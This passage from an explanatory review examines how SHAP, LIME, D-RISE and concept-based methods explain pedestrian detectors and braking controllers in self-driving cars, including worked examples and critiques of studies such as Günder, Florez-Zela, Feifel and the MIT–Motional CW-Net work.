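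The paper compares KernelSHAP, which shows or hides each part of the person completely, with its own method, Beta sampling. Beta sampling draws a visibility between 0 and 1 for each part from a Beta distribution. The researchers set the distribution so that most values fall close to 0 or 1 and the average is 0.67. They chose an average above 0.5 because a detector often finds nothing when too much of the person is missing, and those images provide little information about the parts. A linear regression then turns the detector's scores into one number per part. These numbers are not Shapley values and don't have their guarantees.

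For the main experiment, Günder and colleagues took the 100 largest pedestrians in the dataset, then dropped two that BodyPix could not segment properly. They explained the detection of each remaining pedestrian using 8 altered copies of the image, then repeatedly doubled the number up to 4,096. They divided the body into 14 parts and then into 6, and hid the parts with either random noise or inpainting.

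The torso and the face mattered most in all these settings. The torso's score was clearly higher with noise as the fill than with inpainting. As in the earlier fill-value example, the scores can't show which result is closer to the truth.

Beta sampling gave about the same results with 64 copies as with thousands. KernelSHAP needed more copies, and Günder and colleagues doubt that it always converged, but they don't say which settings caused the problem. A failure to converge would be surprising with six parts, because there are only 2⁶ = 64 coalitions, and 4,096 samples would repeat each of them many times. An engineer could run all 64 instead of sampling. With 14 parts there are 16,384 coalitions, which a detector that takes 10 milliseconds per image could process in under three minutes. The results would still vary somewhat, because hiding the same torso with random noise twice produces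 two different images.

The figure of 64 copies also applies to averages over 98 pedestrians. If the sampling errors are independent, such an average is about ten times as precise as the score for one person. Sixty-four copies may therefore be enough to show what a detector generally relies on, but too few to produce a reliable heatmap of a single pedestrian after a crash.

The restriction to large pedestrians matters more for braking. Günder and colleagues chose them because BodyPix works poorly on people who are far away and appear at low resolution. With the camera from the opening example, a person who fills half the height of a 1,080-pixel frame is about 3 m away, and a car travelling at 50 km/h needs 13.8 m to stop. A pedestrian far enough away for the car to stop in time is much smaller in the image. Her face may cover only a few pixels, so the detector can hardly rely on it in the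 same way. BodyPix also can't separate people in a group, so if two people share a box, hiding "the torso" hides both.

The paper does not independently check whether its explanations are faithful to the detector. It treats KernelSHAP as the standard and reports that Beta sampling gives similar scores. But both methods fit a linear model to similar altered copies of the image, so they could share the same errors.

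### Whether other studies find the same body parts

*Semantically Grounded Explainability for Pedestrian Detection Using Anatomical Proportions and Grid-Based Visualization* (Galdi and Giot) measures how well a detector still performs when fixed fractions of each pedestrian's bounding box are hidden. The researchers filled each hidden area with its mean colour. The detector, Cascade Mask R-CNN, was trained on CrowdHuman, a dataset of crowds, and tested on images taken by drones over university campuses.

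| Hidden area | Average precision | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 86.51 | 57.38 | 90.28 |
| head (top eighth) | 81.98 | 55.09 | 87.45 |
| lower legs (bottom quarter) | 79.83 | 54.53 | 86.26 |
| lower half | 68.37 | 49.74 | 80.52 |
| upper half | 35.25 | 30.22 | 59.96 |

Recall is the percentage of labelled pedestrians that the detector finds, and precision is the percentage of its boxes that are correct. Hiding the upper half of the box lowered average precision by 51 points, compared with 18 points for the lower half, which is the same size.

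Galdi and Giot made heatmaps with Ablation-CAM, which switches off the network's internal feature maps one at a time and weights each map by how much the score drops. For unaltered pedestrians, the average heatmap was hottest on the legs. They take this to mean that the legs supply distinctive local detail while the upper body provides the overall structure, and they warn that current explanation methods may underestimate less conspicuous regions. A simpler reading is that the heatmap doesn't accurately show what the detector relies on. An engineer who trusted it would expect hiding the legs to reduce detection the most, but the detector's results contradict that.

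The detector may have found many of the people counted as missed but misjudged their height. Precision fell to 60% with the upper half hidden, so the detector was still drawing boxes, but many of them were wrong. A box drawn tightly around the visible half of a person has an IoU of 0.5 with the full box, which is close to the limit testers commonly use. A car that estimates distance from the box could then get the person's distance wrong, which is a different fault from missing the person.

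The hiding experiment supports Günder and colleagues' finding about the torso only indirectly, because it never hid the torso alone. Its support for their finding about the face is weaker. Hiding the head caused a drop of 4.5 points, smaller than the drop from hiding the lower legs. This doesn't refute the KernelSHAP result, because hiding a single part and computing its Shapley value are different measurements.

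In earlier studies, Petsiuk and colleagues averaged their D-RISE maps over all the people detected in COCO and found the upper body more important than the rest, whereas SODEx often highlighted arms and legs.

| Method | Images | Parts that mattered most |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | street scenes, largest pedestrians | torso and face |
| D-RISE, averaged | everyday photographs | upper body |
| LIME (SODEx) | everyday photographs, large people | arms and legs |
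| Hiding one area | drone footage | upper half |
| Ablation-CAM | drone footage | legs |

Every study used a different detector, so the table doesn't show whether the disagreement comes from the methods, the images or the detectors. The exception is the last two rows, which describe the same detector on the same footage. On balance, the evidence suggests that detectors rely more on the upper body than on the legs. If that holds for a car's detector, an open van door that hides a pedestrian's head and chest would be more dangerous than a parked car that hides her legs. An engineer could test this with photographs of both situations.

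### The same detector on two sets of street scenes

*Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (Florez-Zela, 2026), a single-author preprint, tests whether explanations checked on one set of roads are equally faithful elsewhere, as a car maker might assume. It uses the YOLOv8s detector, trained on COCO and left unchanged. The images come from PIE and JAAD, two collections of video recorded from moving vehicles, with 300 detected pedestrians from each.

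The audit compares D-RISE with EigenCAM, which draws the dominant pattern of activity in one of the network's layers without reference to any particular pedestrian. It doesn't test SHAP or LIME. It measures faithfulness with the deletion test, so a smaller area under the curve is supposed to mean a more faithful map. These are the D-RISE results, with the pedestrians divided into thirds by the detector's confidence in the full frame:

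| Confidence | PIE: deletion area | PIE: mean detection strength f0 | JAAD: deletion area | JAAD: mean detection strength f0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lowest third | 0.083 | 0.338 | 0.039 | 0.229 |
| middle third | 0.125 | 0.577 | 0.063 | 0.434 |
| highest third | 0.200 | 0.742 | 0.161 | 0.742 |

Read naively, the table shows that D-RISE explains weak detections best, which would be good news for safety. But the deletion area also depends on the height at which the curve starts. Two invented detections show the problem:

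| Share of the image removed | Clear pedestrian | Dim pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| nothing (f0) | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 20% | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 30% | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Deletion area | 0.200 | 0.125 |
| Deletion area divided by f0 | 0.25 | 0.63 |

The first step removes three quarters of the clear pedestrian's score but only one quarter of the dim pedestrian's, so the clear pedestrian's map is better at finding the pixels that matter. The dim pedestrian still has the smaller area under the curve because her score started lower.

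The real data show the same dependence. The rank correlation between deletion area and detection strength was 0.70 in PIE, 0.82 in JAAD and 0.76 overall. For EigenCAM it was 0.74, so the effect probably comes from the test and would also distort a comparison of SHAP or LIME maps. Dividing by f0, as in the last row of the invented example, removes much of the dependence but is unreliable when f0 is close to zero, because a tiny change in the score then causes a large change in the ratio.

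Florez-Zela therefore compares only pedestrians with similar detection strength. A positive gap means that the deletion area was larger in PIE, which suggests that the maps were less faithful there.

| Detection strength | Gap, PIE minus JAAD | 95% interval | Pedestrians (PIE / JAAD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.005 | −0.004 to 0.015 | 30 / 76 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.034 | 0.013 to 0.055 | 47 / 40 |
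| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.043 | 0.023 to 0.063 | 69 / 61 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.048 | 0.030 to 0.066 | 122 / 81 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.011 | −0.013 to 0.034 | 32 / 42 |

The gaps in the three middle groups remain significant after correction for multiple tests and are large compared with D-RISE's average deletion area of 0.112. If we pick one pedestrian at random from each dataset within one of these groups, the PIE pedestrian has the larger deletion area about 70% of the time.

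EigenCAM did much worse than D-RISE, with an average area of 0.350. None of its gaps between the datasets was significant, but its results also varied more. In the group from 0.6 to 0.8, its gap was 0.061, larger than D-RISE's.

Florez-Zela treats the gap as a difference in faithfulness, but the pedestrians in PIE may be easier to recognise from the remaining pixels, which would raise the deletion area however the pixels were ranked. The audit could have distinguished these explanations by also removing pixels in random order. If the random curves showed the same gap, the maps would not be its cause. Florez-Zela mentions differences in size, occlusion and lighting as possible causes, but the audit had too few pedestrians of each kind to examine these properly.

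According to the paper's text, the test removes up to 50% of the image, but the list of settings gives a maximum of 30%. Each test image is a crop about three times as wide and three times as tall as the pedestrian's box, so the box fills about one ninth of it. If a map leads the test to remove the box first, and the score falls steadily from 0.742 to zero as the box disappears, the area under the curve is 0.08 with a 50% maximum and 0.14 with a 30% maximum. That difference is larger than any of the significant gaps. The comparison between PIE and JAAD may still hold, because both used the same setting, but nobody can reproduce the absolute values without knowing which maximum was used.

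The crop also changes what the maps explain. YOLOv8s shrinks a frame 1,920 pixels wide to 640, so a pedestrian 68 pixels tall is about 23 pixels tall in the network's input. If the software enlarges her crop to the same 640 pixels, she is more than 200 pixels tall. The results suggest that the crop affects detection, since no pedestrian in the lowest third of PIE had a confidence above 0.284 in the full frame, yet the average detection strength in the crops was 0.338. The audit therefore explains how the detector responds to a close-up, which may differ from how it responds to the full street scene it would receive in a car. It also leaves out any scenery more than one box width or height away.

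### Pedestrians without a box

The detector had found all 600 pedestrians in the audit. Florez-Zela began with 6,000 labelled pedestrians from each dataset and kept those for whom the detector returned a box with an IoU of at least 0.5. In PIE, 1,614 pedestrians (27%) had no such box, and in JAAD 1,253 (21%). The audit excluded them because there was no detection to explain.

These are missed detections at an extremely low confidence threshold of 0.001. A car would use a higher threshold and miss more pedestrians. In PIE, a threshold of 0.284 would also drop the third of matched pedestrians with the lowest confidence, raising the share missed to 51%. In JAAD, a threshold of only 0.164 would raise the share missed to 47%.

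The figures are not typical of a production car, because YOLOv8s is a small general-purpose detector and the sample included people only 30 pixels tall, who are 10 pixels tall in the detector's input. But explaining only successful detections would be a problem with any detector, because it provides no direct information about the people the car is most likely to hit. A detector could have excellent heatmaps for every pedestrian it finds and still miss one in ten.

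One workaround, described earlier, is to use the human-drawn box as the target and record the scores of any weak candidates near it. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that if the resulting map highlights part of the object, the detector recognised useful features and probably lost the object at a later step, such as non-maximum suppression. If the map highlights nothing, the detector may never have learned the features. In one of their examples, the detector missed a backpack, but the map still highlighted its straps.

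D-RISE maps are usually rescaled before display, so a map whose highest score is 0.003 can look as vivid as one whose highest score is 0.8. An empty map may mean that the detector doesn't recognise the person, or only that the software discarded weak candidate detections before computing the score.

Shapley values behave strangely for a missed pedestrian. They must add up to the score of the original image minus the score with everything hidden, and both may be zero. Suppose there are only two parts, the person and the background:

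| Visible parts | Target score |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| background | 0 |
| person | 0.60 |
| both (the original photograph) | 0 |

Adding the person raises the detection score by 0.60 if she is added before the background and by nothing if she is added after it, so her Shapley value is 0.30. The background's is −0.30, and the two values sum to zero, as they must. The engineer can learn from this that the background suppresses the detection. But the 0.30 isn't a sign that the detector nearly found the pedestrian, because it didn't find her at all in the real photograph.

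### Changing the image until the detector finds her

Kuroki and Yamasaki used negative values of this kind to recover the missed person described earlier. They blacked out the lowest-ranked pixels first and needed to hide only a few before the detector found the person. Hiding a few pixels with negative values also corrected a box around a cat that had included the cat's reflection in a nearby car.

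Following a ranking doesn't guarantee the smallest possible change that restores the detection, and the change may not reveal the cause of the miss, which is what an engineer would want from it. Kuroki and Yamasaki used a similar procedure to make a correctly detected truck be detected as a car, and a fork as a spoon. If hiding selected pixels can produce false detections, a restored detection might also be an artefact of the black patches.

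As a control, the engineer could apply the same patches to a photograph of the same street without the pedestrian. If the detector still detects a person there, the patches created the detection. Otherwise, the background was probably interfering.

She could also try changes that could happen on a road. If a detector had returned no box for the dummy in reflective strips in frames from the IIHS tests, she could paint out the strips and see whether it then returned one. She would have to paint out the strips in combination as well as one at a time. If any single strip were enough to prevent the detection, painting out one and leaving the rest would change nothing, and she would wrongly conclude that none of the strips mattered.

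### Finding the step that lost the pedestrian

An engineer with access to the detector's internals can better explain some missed detections by applying gradient methods to the boxes the detector discards. Before filtering, a detector computes many candidate boxes, including some close to a person it later misses. *DExT* takes the candidate nearest to the human-drawn box and uses gradients to explain its class score or its coordinates. In one example, the detector SSD512 missed a person because it had classified the nearest box as background.

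In *What's in the Black Box?*, Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022) trace a missed object through the detector, without heatmaps, to identify the step that lost it. They first check whether any adjusted box fits the object well enough. If one does, they look at its class scores, and if none does, they check whether a candidate box fitted before the detector adjusted it. There are five possible outcomes. The last column below is an inference about what an engineer could usefully explain in each case.

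| Where the detector lost the pedestrian | What happened | What a heatmap could explain |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | No candidate region fitted her | the score that ranks candidate regions, if the detector has one |
| Box adjustment | A region fitted her, but the detector moved the box away | the box coordinates |
| Confusion with another class | A box fitted, but only another class, such as bicycle, passed the threshold | the scores for both classes |
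| Confusion with background | A box fitted, but no class passed the threshold | the pedestrian score of that box |
| Suppression | A correct box existed, but non-maximum suppression deleted it | nothing, because the discarded boxes already show the cause |

The last case can arise when two people walk close together. A heatmap of the hidden person might look normal because the detector did recognise her, so an engineer who studied only the heatmap could waste days on the training data.

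Miller and colleagues studied why Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet miss objects, testing them on COCO, on photographs taken in poor light, and on images collected by robots. The causes differed considerably between COCO and the robot images, so an engineer can't learn from a standard benchmark why a detector will miss people on a particular road. They also found that errors that look like badly placed boxes mostly came from the classifier. The detector often produced a well-placed box but gave it too low a score, so someone who saw only the final output would have tried to fix the wrong component.

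Their procedure covers detectors that start from a grid of preset boxes and would need to be adapted for others. It also identifies only the step that failed, not the cause. If the result is "confusion with background", the engineer still has to find out what made the pedestrian look like background. LIME, SHAP or DExT could help with that, and an engineer who has run the check first will know which number to explain.

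### Detectors built to be interpretable

All these workarounds try to explain the outputs of detectors that were not designed to be interpretable. Feifel's dissertation, *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks* (University of Oldenburg, defended December 2025), instead changes the detector to make it interpretable.

The first design uses prototypes, which are four reference vectors that the network learns during training. It recognises the centre of a pedestrian by how close the features at that point are to one of these vectors. Feifel compared it with an ordinary detector of the same basic design on Cityscapes, a dataset of real street scenes. The comparison used the share of missed pedestrians, averaged over several permitted rates of false alarms. This measure covers only clearly visible people and doesn't count errors in the size or position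 of a box as false alarms.

| | Foreground | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary detector | 1.16% | 3.07% |
| Prototype detector | 0.16% | 3.66% |

The foreground result is impressive and contradicts the common assumption that an interpretable model must be less accurate, but the size of the gain is uncertain. When Feifel retrained the ordinary detector and selected the best version by this same measure, its foreground figure fell from 2.61% to 1.16% with no change to the design. A fall of one percentage point could therefore be partly due to chance in training. The interpretable detector did slightly worse on people further away, for whom there is more time to brake.

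The prototypes were also hard to interpret. Feifel displayed the five pedestrians closest to each of the four prototypes and found it hard to tell what distinguished one group from another. An engineer would learn that a pedestrian resembled prototype 3 without knowing what prototype 3 represents.

The second design fixes this by using named concepts. The network learns one vector each for head, torso, arm and leg, and labels every pixel by its distance to them. Feifel trained it on synthetic street scenes, where the labels are generated with the images, and compared it with an ordinary detector that also marks body parts.

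| Synthetic images, foreground | Ordinary | Concept-based |
|---|---|---|
| Average miss rate, MDLA network | 2.71% | 2.44% |
| Average miss rate, HRNet network | 3.24% | 3.38% |
| Missed at 0.1 ghost detections per image | 2.26% | 2.06% |
| Missed at 1 false positive per image | 1.73% | 1.92% |
| Concept quality (1 is perfect) | 0.52 | 0.85 |

Ghost detections are false alarms other than misplaced boxes. Accuracy hardly changed, but concept quality clearly improved. This score measures how well the network's features for each body part separate from those for the background. Shifts in hue lowered a stricter version of the score by 0.11, while changes in brightness and saturation had almost no effect.

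The concepts helped most when the detector moved from synthetic to real streets:

| Training | Average miss rate, foreground | Overlap of marked body parts with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, synthetic images only | 11.74% | 47.88% |
| Concept-based, synthetic images only | 9.98% | 60.07% |
| Concept-based, plus unlabelled real images | 3.09% | 66.72% |
| Ordinary, labelled real images | 0.24% | 74.94% |

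Adding unlabelled real images removed most of the remaining errors, which could save a developer a lot of labelling. The miss rate was still almost 13 times that of the ordinary detector trained with labels for real streets.

It is less clear how much the concepts explain. They determine which pixels the network marks as head or leg, but separate outputs predict the pedestrian's box. A simple rule then checks that the box contains at least one body part. The network could in principle draw the box because of a kerb, mark the legs correctly, and still pass the check. Similarly, the end-to-end driving system displays boxes that its brake command may not depend on. Feifel's dissertation leaves out post-hoc methods, so it doesn't show whether LIME or SHAP would also attribute the boxes to body parts.

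For a missed pedestrian, however, the second design has an advantage over methods that can only explain detections. It marks body parts across the whole image whether or not it draws a box. If it marks a head and two legs but returns no box, the engineer knows that the network recognised the parts but failed to combine them into a person. The current rule uses body parts only to check existing boxes. For future work, Feifel proposes assembling the marked parts into whole people and using several video frames instead of one.

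## Explaining the decision to brake

Many of SHAP's difficulties with pedestrian detectors come from the size of the input. A camera frame has millions of pixels, so the user has to group them, choose a fill value and sample the coalitions. A car's speed controller, however, may use only a handful of numbers, such as the car's speed and the distance to the object ahead. Five inputs have only 2⁵ = 32 coalitions, so software can easily evaluate them all.

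### A controller with seven inputs

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Longitudinal Control* (Liessner, Dohmen and Wiering, 2021) applied SHAP to a controller that drives a simulated car along a single-lane road. The controller learned by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by a numerical reward. It lost reward for driving slowly, speeding, using energy and changing acceleration abruptly.

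The controller reads seven numbers: the car's speed, its previous acceleration, the current speed limit, the next two limits and the distance to each. Its output runs from −1 (hardest braking) to 1 (full acceleration). This is the explanation for one moment, 270 m into a test drive and shortly after the limit has risen to 120 km/h:

| Input | Reading | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | | 0.08 |
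| Current speed limit | 33.3 m/s | 1.45 |
| Car's speed | 21.7 m/s | −0.78 |
| Previous acceleration | 2.1 m/s² | 0.09 |
| The other four inputs together | | 0.16 |
| Output | | 1.00 |

The car is accelerating fully, mainly because the speed limit is high. Liessner and colleagues also coloured each input's curve along the whole route by its SHAP value. At around 300 m, the short distance to a lower speed limit pushes the controller towards braking. If a high speed had pushed it towards more acceleration, an engineer would have had good reason to suspect a fault.

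This is much easier to read than a heatmap, because every input has a name and a unit. But Liessner and colleagues judged the explanations by whether they made sense to someone who knows about driving, which tests plausibility. They also approximated the SHAP values, although seven inputs have only 128 coalitions. With 100 recorded states to fill in the hidden inputs, an exact calculation would need 12,800 runs of a small network, which would probably take less than a second.

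One of the paper's conclusions doesn't follow from the test drive. The inputs for the second upcoming speed limit had SHAP values close to zero, and the paper infers that this information seems less important to the controller. But the route never had two changes of limit within the controller's 150 m range, so the distance to the second limit stayed at 150 m throughout. The SHAP software took its comparison states from the same drive, so hiding the distance meant replacing 150 m with 150 m, and its SHAP value had to be zero.

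The same would happen with a braking controller. If nobody crosses the road during the test drive, the pedestrian-distance input may get a SHAP value of zero, however hard the controller would brake for a pedestrian. The simulated road had no pedestrians or other vehicles, so the study shows how SHAP works on a controller but not how well it explains an emergency stop.

### Readings that can't occur together

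The radar-and-camera prototype from the opening section brakes only if the camera score, the distance (at most 25 m) and the time to collision all meet its conditions. Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h and brakes for a pedestrian 25 m ahead. An engineer could compare this moment with one when the nearest object was a signpost 60 m away, or with the video frame just before the car braked.

| | Camera score high enough | Distance | Time to collision | Brakes |
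|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | yes | 25.0 m | 1.8 s | yes |
| One frame earlier | yes | 25.5 m | 1.8 s | no |
| Quiet moment | no | 60 m | 4.3 s | no |

If she fills hidden inputs with readings from the quiet moment, when none of the three conditions holds, the car brakes only when all three present readings are visible, so each reading gets a Shapley value of 1/3. If she fills them from the previous frame, the distance gets 1 and the other two get 0. Both results are exact. The first explains why the car brakes here rather than on an empty road, and the second explains why it brakes now rather than a thirtieth of a second earlier. An investigator who wants to know why a car braked so late needs the second.

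Filling in values from the quiet moment also produces combinations that could not occur on a road. When only the time to collision is visible, the software pairs 1.8 seconds with a distance of 60 m. That implies a closing speed of 120 km/h, which would require the pedestrian to run towards the car at 70 km/h. The prototype's fixed rule can handle this because it checks each reading separately. A learned controller will not have been trained on anything similar, so its output could be almost anything, but that output is still used to calculate the SHAP values.

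Liessner and colleagues did not test the controller on random inputs, because these might form combinations absent from its training data. But the usual version of SHAP can create such combinations even when explaining realistic moments, because it fills in hidden inputs without regard to the others.

In *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*, Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues (2024) measured how much the choice of comparison states affects SHAP values. They applied KernelSHAP to learned controllers for a simulated lunar lander and five simulated walking or swimming robots, and compared values based on a few recorded states with values based on 1,000. Five states were enough to bring the error well below the normal variation of the SHAP values, and states chosen by clustering gave smaller errors than states picked at random.

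This is encouraging for computing time, but it doesn't resolve the problem of impossible combinations. The reference values came from 1,000 states that KernelSHAP mixed in the same way, so an error caused by the mixing would appear in both sets of values and cancel out when the two are compared.

### When a low average hides a critical input

Engelhardt and colleagues also tested whether SHAP identifies the inputs a controller needs. They measured each input's overall importance by averaging the size of its SHAP values over many moments. Then they replaced one input at a time with its average value, ran the controller 100 times, and measured its performance. If SHAP ranks the inputs correctly, replacing the most important ones should reduce performance most, giving a correlation between importance and performance close to −1.

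| Simulated task | Correlation between importance and performance with the input hidden |
|---|---|
| Swimmer | −0.91 |
| Lunar lander | −0.83 |
| Walker | −0.69 |
| Ant | −0.56 |
| Half cheetah | −0.53 |
| Hopper | −0.04 |

Hiding any of the hopper's inputs led to almost the same collapse. In other tasks, some inputs with low SHAP importance turned out to be critical. Engelhardt and colleagues watched recordings of these runs and saw that the robot had always fallen over or reached a state that ended the run early. They suspect that SHAP is least reliable where a small error can cause sudden, irreversible failure, but they leave the reason to future work.

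Averaging SHAP values over all driving can understate inputs that matter mainly in emergencies. Suppose, as an invented example, that a controller's SHAP values cover 10,000 moments of driving. At 20 of those moments, the pedestrian's distance changes the brake command by 1.0, and at the rest it has no effect, so its average importance is 0.002. The slope of the road changes the command by 0.05 at every moment, so its average importance is 25 times as high. Yet hiding the distance from the controller could kill someone, while hiding the slope would make the ride slightly rougher. A car maker should therefore compute importance separately for emergencies and also test in simulation what happens when each input is hidden.

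Hiding inputs one at a time can miss their combined importance. Engelhardt and colleagues found that the controller could work without any one of several inputs, yet often broke down completely when they hid those inputs together.

They also warn that a sudden change in an input's SHAP value is easy to mistake for a change in the input's role. In one of their plots, an input's SHAP value drops from strongly positive to strongly negative just as the controller's output makes the same jump. SHAP values have to add up to the output minus its average, so when a car goes from accelerating to full braking, some of them must change abruptly, even if the controller uses the same inputs in the same way as before.

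### One action in a sequence

A car stops through many small decisions, and a single one may matter a great deal or hardly at all. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, separate three things that Shapley values can explain about a controller:

- its behaviour, meaning the probability that it chooses a certain action now;
- the outcome, meaning the total reward it can expect from now on;
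- its prediction of that total, which may be wrong.

Suppose a controller issues a command every tenth of a second, and hiding the pedestrian's distance for one step would stop it from braking during that step. At 50 km/h, the car would travel another 1.4 m before it started to brake. Without that delay, it needs 13.8 m to stop. If the pedestrian is 25 m away, the car has 11.2 m to spare, so the delay hardly changes the outcome. If she is 15 m away, it has only 1.2 m to spare, so the delay would make it hit her at low speed. The distance explains the brake command equally well in both cases but explains the outcome only in the second, a difference that explanations of the command alone would miss.

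Beechey and Şimşek also handle hidden inputs in a way that avoids the pedestrian running at 70 km/h. For each coalition, they average the controller's behaviour over the states it visits that match the visible inputs. If the time to collision is visible and the car always travels at 50 km/h, a reading of 1.8 seconds occurs only with a distance of 25 m.

Averaging only over realistic readings can give credit to an input that the controller ignores. Suppose the controller brakes whenever the distance is 25 m or less, which happens in 2% of all moments, and never reads the time to collision. At a constant speed, either reading can be calculated from the other, so knowing either one alone raises the expected probability of braking from 0.02 to 1. Each therefore gets a Shapley value of 0.49, even though the controller uses only the distance. The usual version of SHAP would correctly give the time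 to collision a value of zero, but it would test the controller on impossible combinations of readings. That version is better for checking whether the software uses a sensor, while the realistic average might be better for studying which information goes along with braking.

Exact values of this kind take too much computation for most tasks, so Beechey and Şimşek's method, FastSVERL, trains neural networks to estimate them. One network learns the average behaviour for each coalition, and a second learns to output the Shapley values in a single pass. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with eight inputs and 53 states, the mean squared error against exact values fell below 0.01. For a probability, a mean squared error of 0.01 typically means that estimates are off by about 0.1, which is tolerable when a contribution is 0.5 but makes the estimate useless when it is 0.05.

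They also ran versions with up to 36 inputs and at least 280 billion states. Training took a similar number of steps at each size, but nobody can compute the exact values for versions this large, so the accuracy is unknown. In an extension, they replaced the first network with single random samples from the matching states, which halved the training time and removed one source of error.

A trained explainer can also become less accurate when the controller it explains changes. When Beechey and Şimşek trained both together, the explanations became much less accurate while the controller was improving quickly, unless they updated the explainer at least ten times for every controller update. A car maker would have to retrain the explainer after each change to the driving software.

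The largest obstacle for cars is that speed and distance vary continuously. Beechey and Şimşek describe this as a key challenge, because recorded experience covers a continuous space only thinly. The problem is worse for emergencies, the cases an investigator would ask about, because few recorded moments will match a pedestrian 15 m ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h.

### Did the planner brake for the pedestrian or the van?

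For a planner that takes a list of objects as input, as PlanT does, hiding an input can be as simple as deleting an object from the list. This avoids many of the problems with fill values, because a street with a van removed is still an ordinary street. Ten objects have 1,024 coalitions, which is few enough to run the planner on every one.

Suppose the planner's object list can include a pedestrian and a van, and its brake command ranges from 0 to 1. The command is 0 with neither object, 0.2 with only the van, and 0.9 with the pedestrian, whether or not the van is listed. The Shapley values are 0.8 for the pedestrian and 0.1 for the van. In the real scene, which has both, deleting the van leaves the command at 0.9. The van therefore wasn't necessary for this stop, although the planner would have slowed down a little for the van alone.

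Atakishiyev and colleagues describe a similar test on images, in which earlier researchers removed a pedestrian from a street scene and the driving model's decision changed from "Stop" to "Go". Such a result shows that the model stopped for the pedestrian, at least if the removal left no artifacts in the image.

Removing an object can still make a scene unrealistic. If the car in front is braking for the pedestrian, deleting her leaves a car that brakes for no visible reason. Deleting a van from the list also doesn't add the people who were hidden behind it. Even so, objects are a better unit than pixels or single readings for explaining a stop, provided the planner triggered the braking.

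### CW-Net: a planner that has to use named concepts

SHAP and LIME leave the planner unchanged. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) describes the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), which changes the planner so that it produces its own explanation. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the robotaxi company Motional developed CW-Net, and the final paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

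MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes how CW-Net works. The planner's neural network first condenses the camera and lidar data into an internal summary of the scene. CW-Net sits in the middle of the network and turns that summary into scores for concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The last part of the planner must use these scores when it decides what the car should do. The car displays the concepts as it drives. The developers trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled examples and trained it to copy the original planner's decisions.

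The team tried it on a real car with a safety driver. Tomov (2026) says in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that the planner was an earlier, experimental version with notable gaps. He is an engineer at Motional and one of the paper's two senior authors, so his account and MIT's both come from the institutions that built the system.

In one of the three cases Kenny and colleagues report, the car stopped near parked cars. They used a parallel version of CW-Net in this case, which computes the concepts alongside the planner without influencing its choice. The explanation it displayed may still have been right, but the evidence for it is of the same kind as for a post-hoc explanation.

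In another case, the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone. The safety driver assumed the cone was the cause, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. CW-Net's display indicated that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle, although there was none. The driver would hardly have guessed this explanation without the display.

In the third case, the car stopped reliably whenever it approached a cyclist, and the safety driver took this to mean that the planner had responded to the cyclist. The concepts on the display suggested that it hadn't. According to Tomov, the car as a whole detected the cyclist properly, but the experimental planner didn't base its decisions on him. MIT News reports that the planner had chosen a path that would have led to a collision, and that the car stopped only because a separate emergency-braking procedure took over at close range. After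 seeing the display, the driver became more cautious around the cyclist, and later analysis confirmed that he was right to.

Kenny and colleagues left out a fourth case because its cause was the trajectory generator, the component that proposes paths. CW-Net's concepts explain how the planner chooses among those paths, so they can't explain why the generator didn't propose a better one.

### Whether the display helps people predict the car

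The road tests show what happened to a safety driver in only a few situations, so the team also ran an online study, reported in the preprint, with 120 participants and real driving situations from Las Vegas. MIT News reports that the explanations significantly improved people's ability to predict what the car would do. Predicting behavior is a demanding test, and heatmaps of image classifiers did little to help people in the similar studies described earlier. However, no study has given the same people both kinds of explanation for the same car, so the size of any advantage is unknown.

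Better predictions also don't prove that the explanation gives the true cause. If a warning light came on one second before every stop, people could predict each stop but still wouldn't know why the car was braking. The explanation "Approaching stopped vehicle" partly works the same way, because most people who read it expect the car to brake.

Much therefore depends on whether the concept scores are correct. Kenny and colleagues report both accuracy and precision, the share of a concept's alarms that are right. Accuracy is not very informative for rare concepts, because a classifier can be highly accurate even when most of its alarms are false. Suppose a cyclist is close by in 100 of 10,000 scenes. A classifier that detects 80 of them and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other scenes is about 99% accurate, but it produces 99 false alarms and only 80 correct ones.

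| | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier described above | 98.8% | 45% |
| Classifier that never reports a cyclist | 99.0% | none, as it makes no reports |

The useless classifier has the higher accuracy. Neither column directly shows how many cyclists each classifier misses, which is 20 out of 100 for the first and all of them for the second. The number missed matters most in a case like the cyclist's, where the driver had to draw a conclusion from a concept that did not light up. When "close to cyclist" stays dark, the planner may have ignored him, or the concept classifier may just have failed to recognise him. The display gave the team a reason to investigate, and the follow-up analysis established the cause.

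### Why a faithful heatmap could have misled the driver

The road tests didn't include heatmaps, but an engineer could have applied SHAP to the car's detector in the cyclist case. The detector had found the cyclist, so a faithful heatmap would probably have highlighted his body and the bicycle. The heatmap would have correctly explained the detection, but anyone who read it as an explanation of the stop would have wrongly concluded that the planner braked for the cyclist. The safety driver made the same mistake without a heatmap.

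No improvement to SHAP would fix this, because the heatmap answers a question about the detector and the fault was in the planner. The engineer needs tests whose results differ depending on which component braked:

| Test | If the planner braked for the cyclist | If only the backup braked |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap of the detector | highlights the cyclist | highlights the cyclist |
| Remove the cyclist and repeat the drive | car drives on | car drives on |
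| Replay the scene in simulation with the backup off | car stops | car hits the cyclist |
| Read the log of brake orders | planner gave the order | backup gave the order |
| Examine the speed | probably early, gentle braking | probably late, hard braking |

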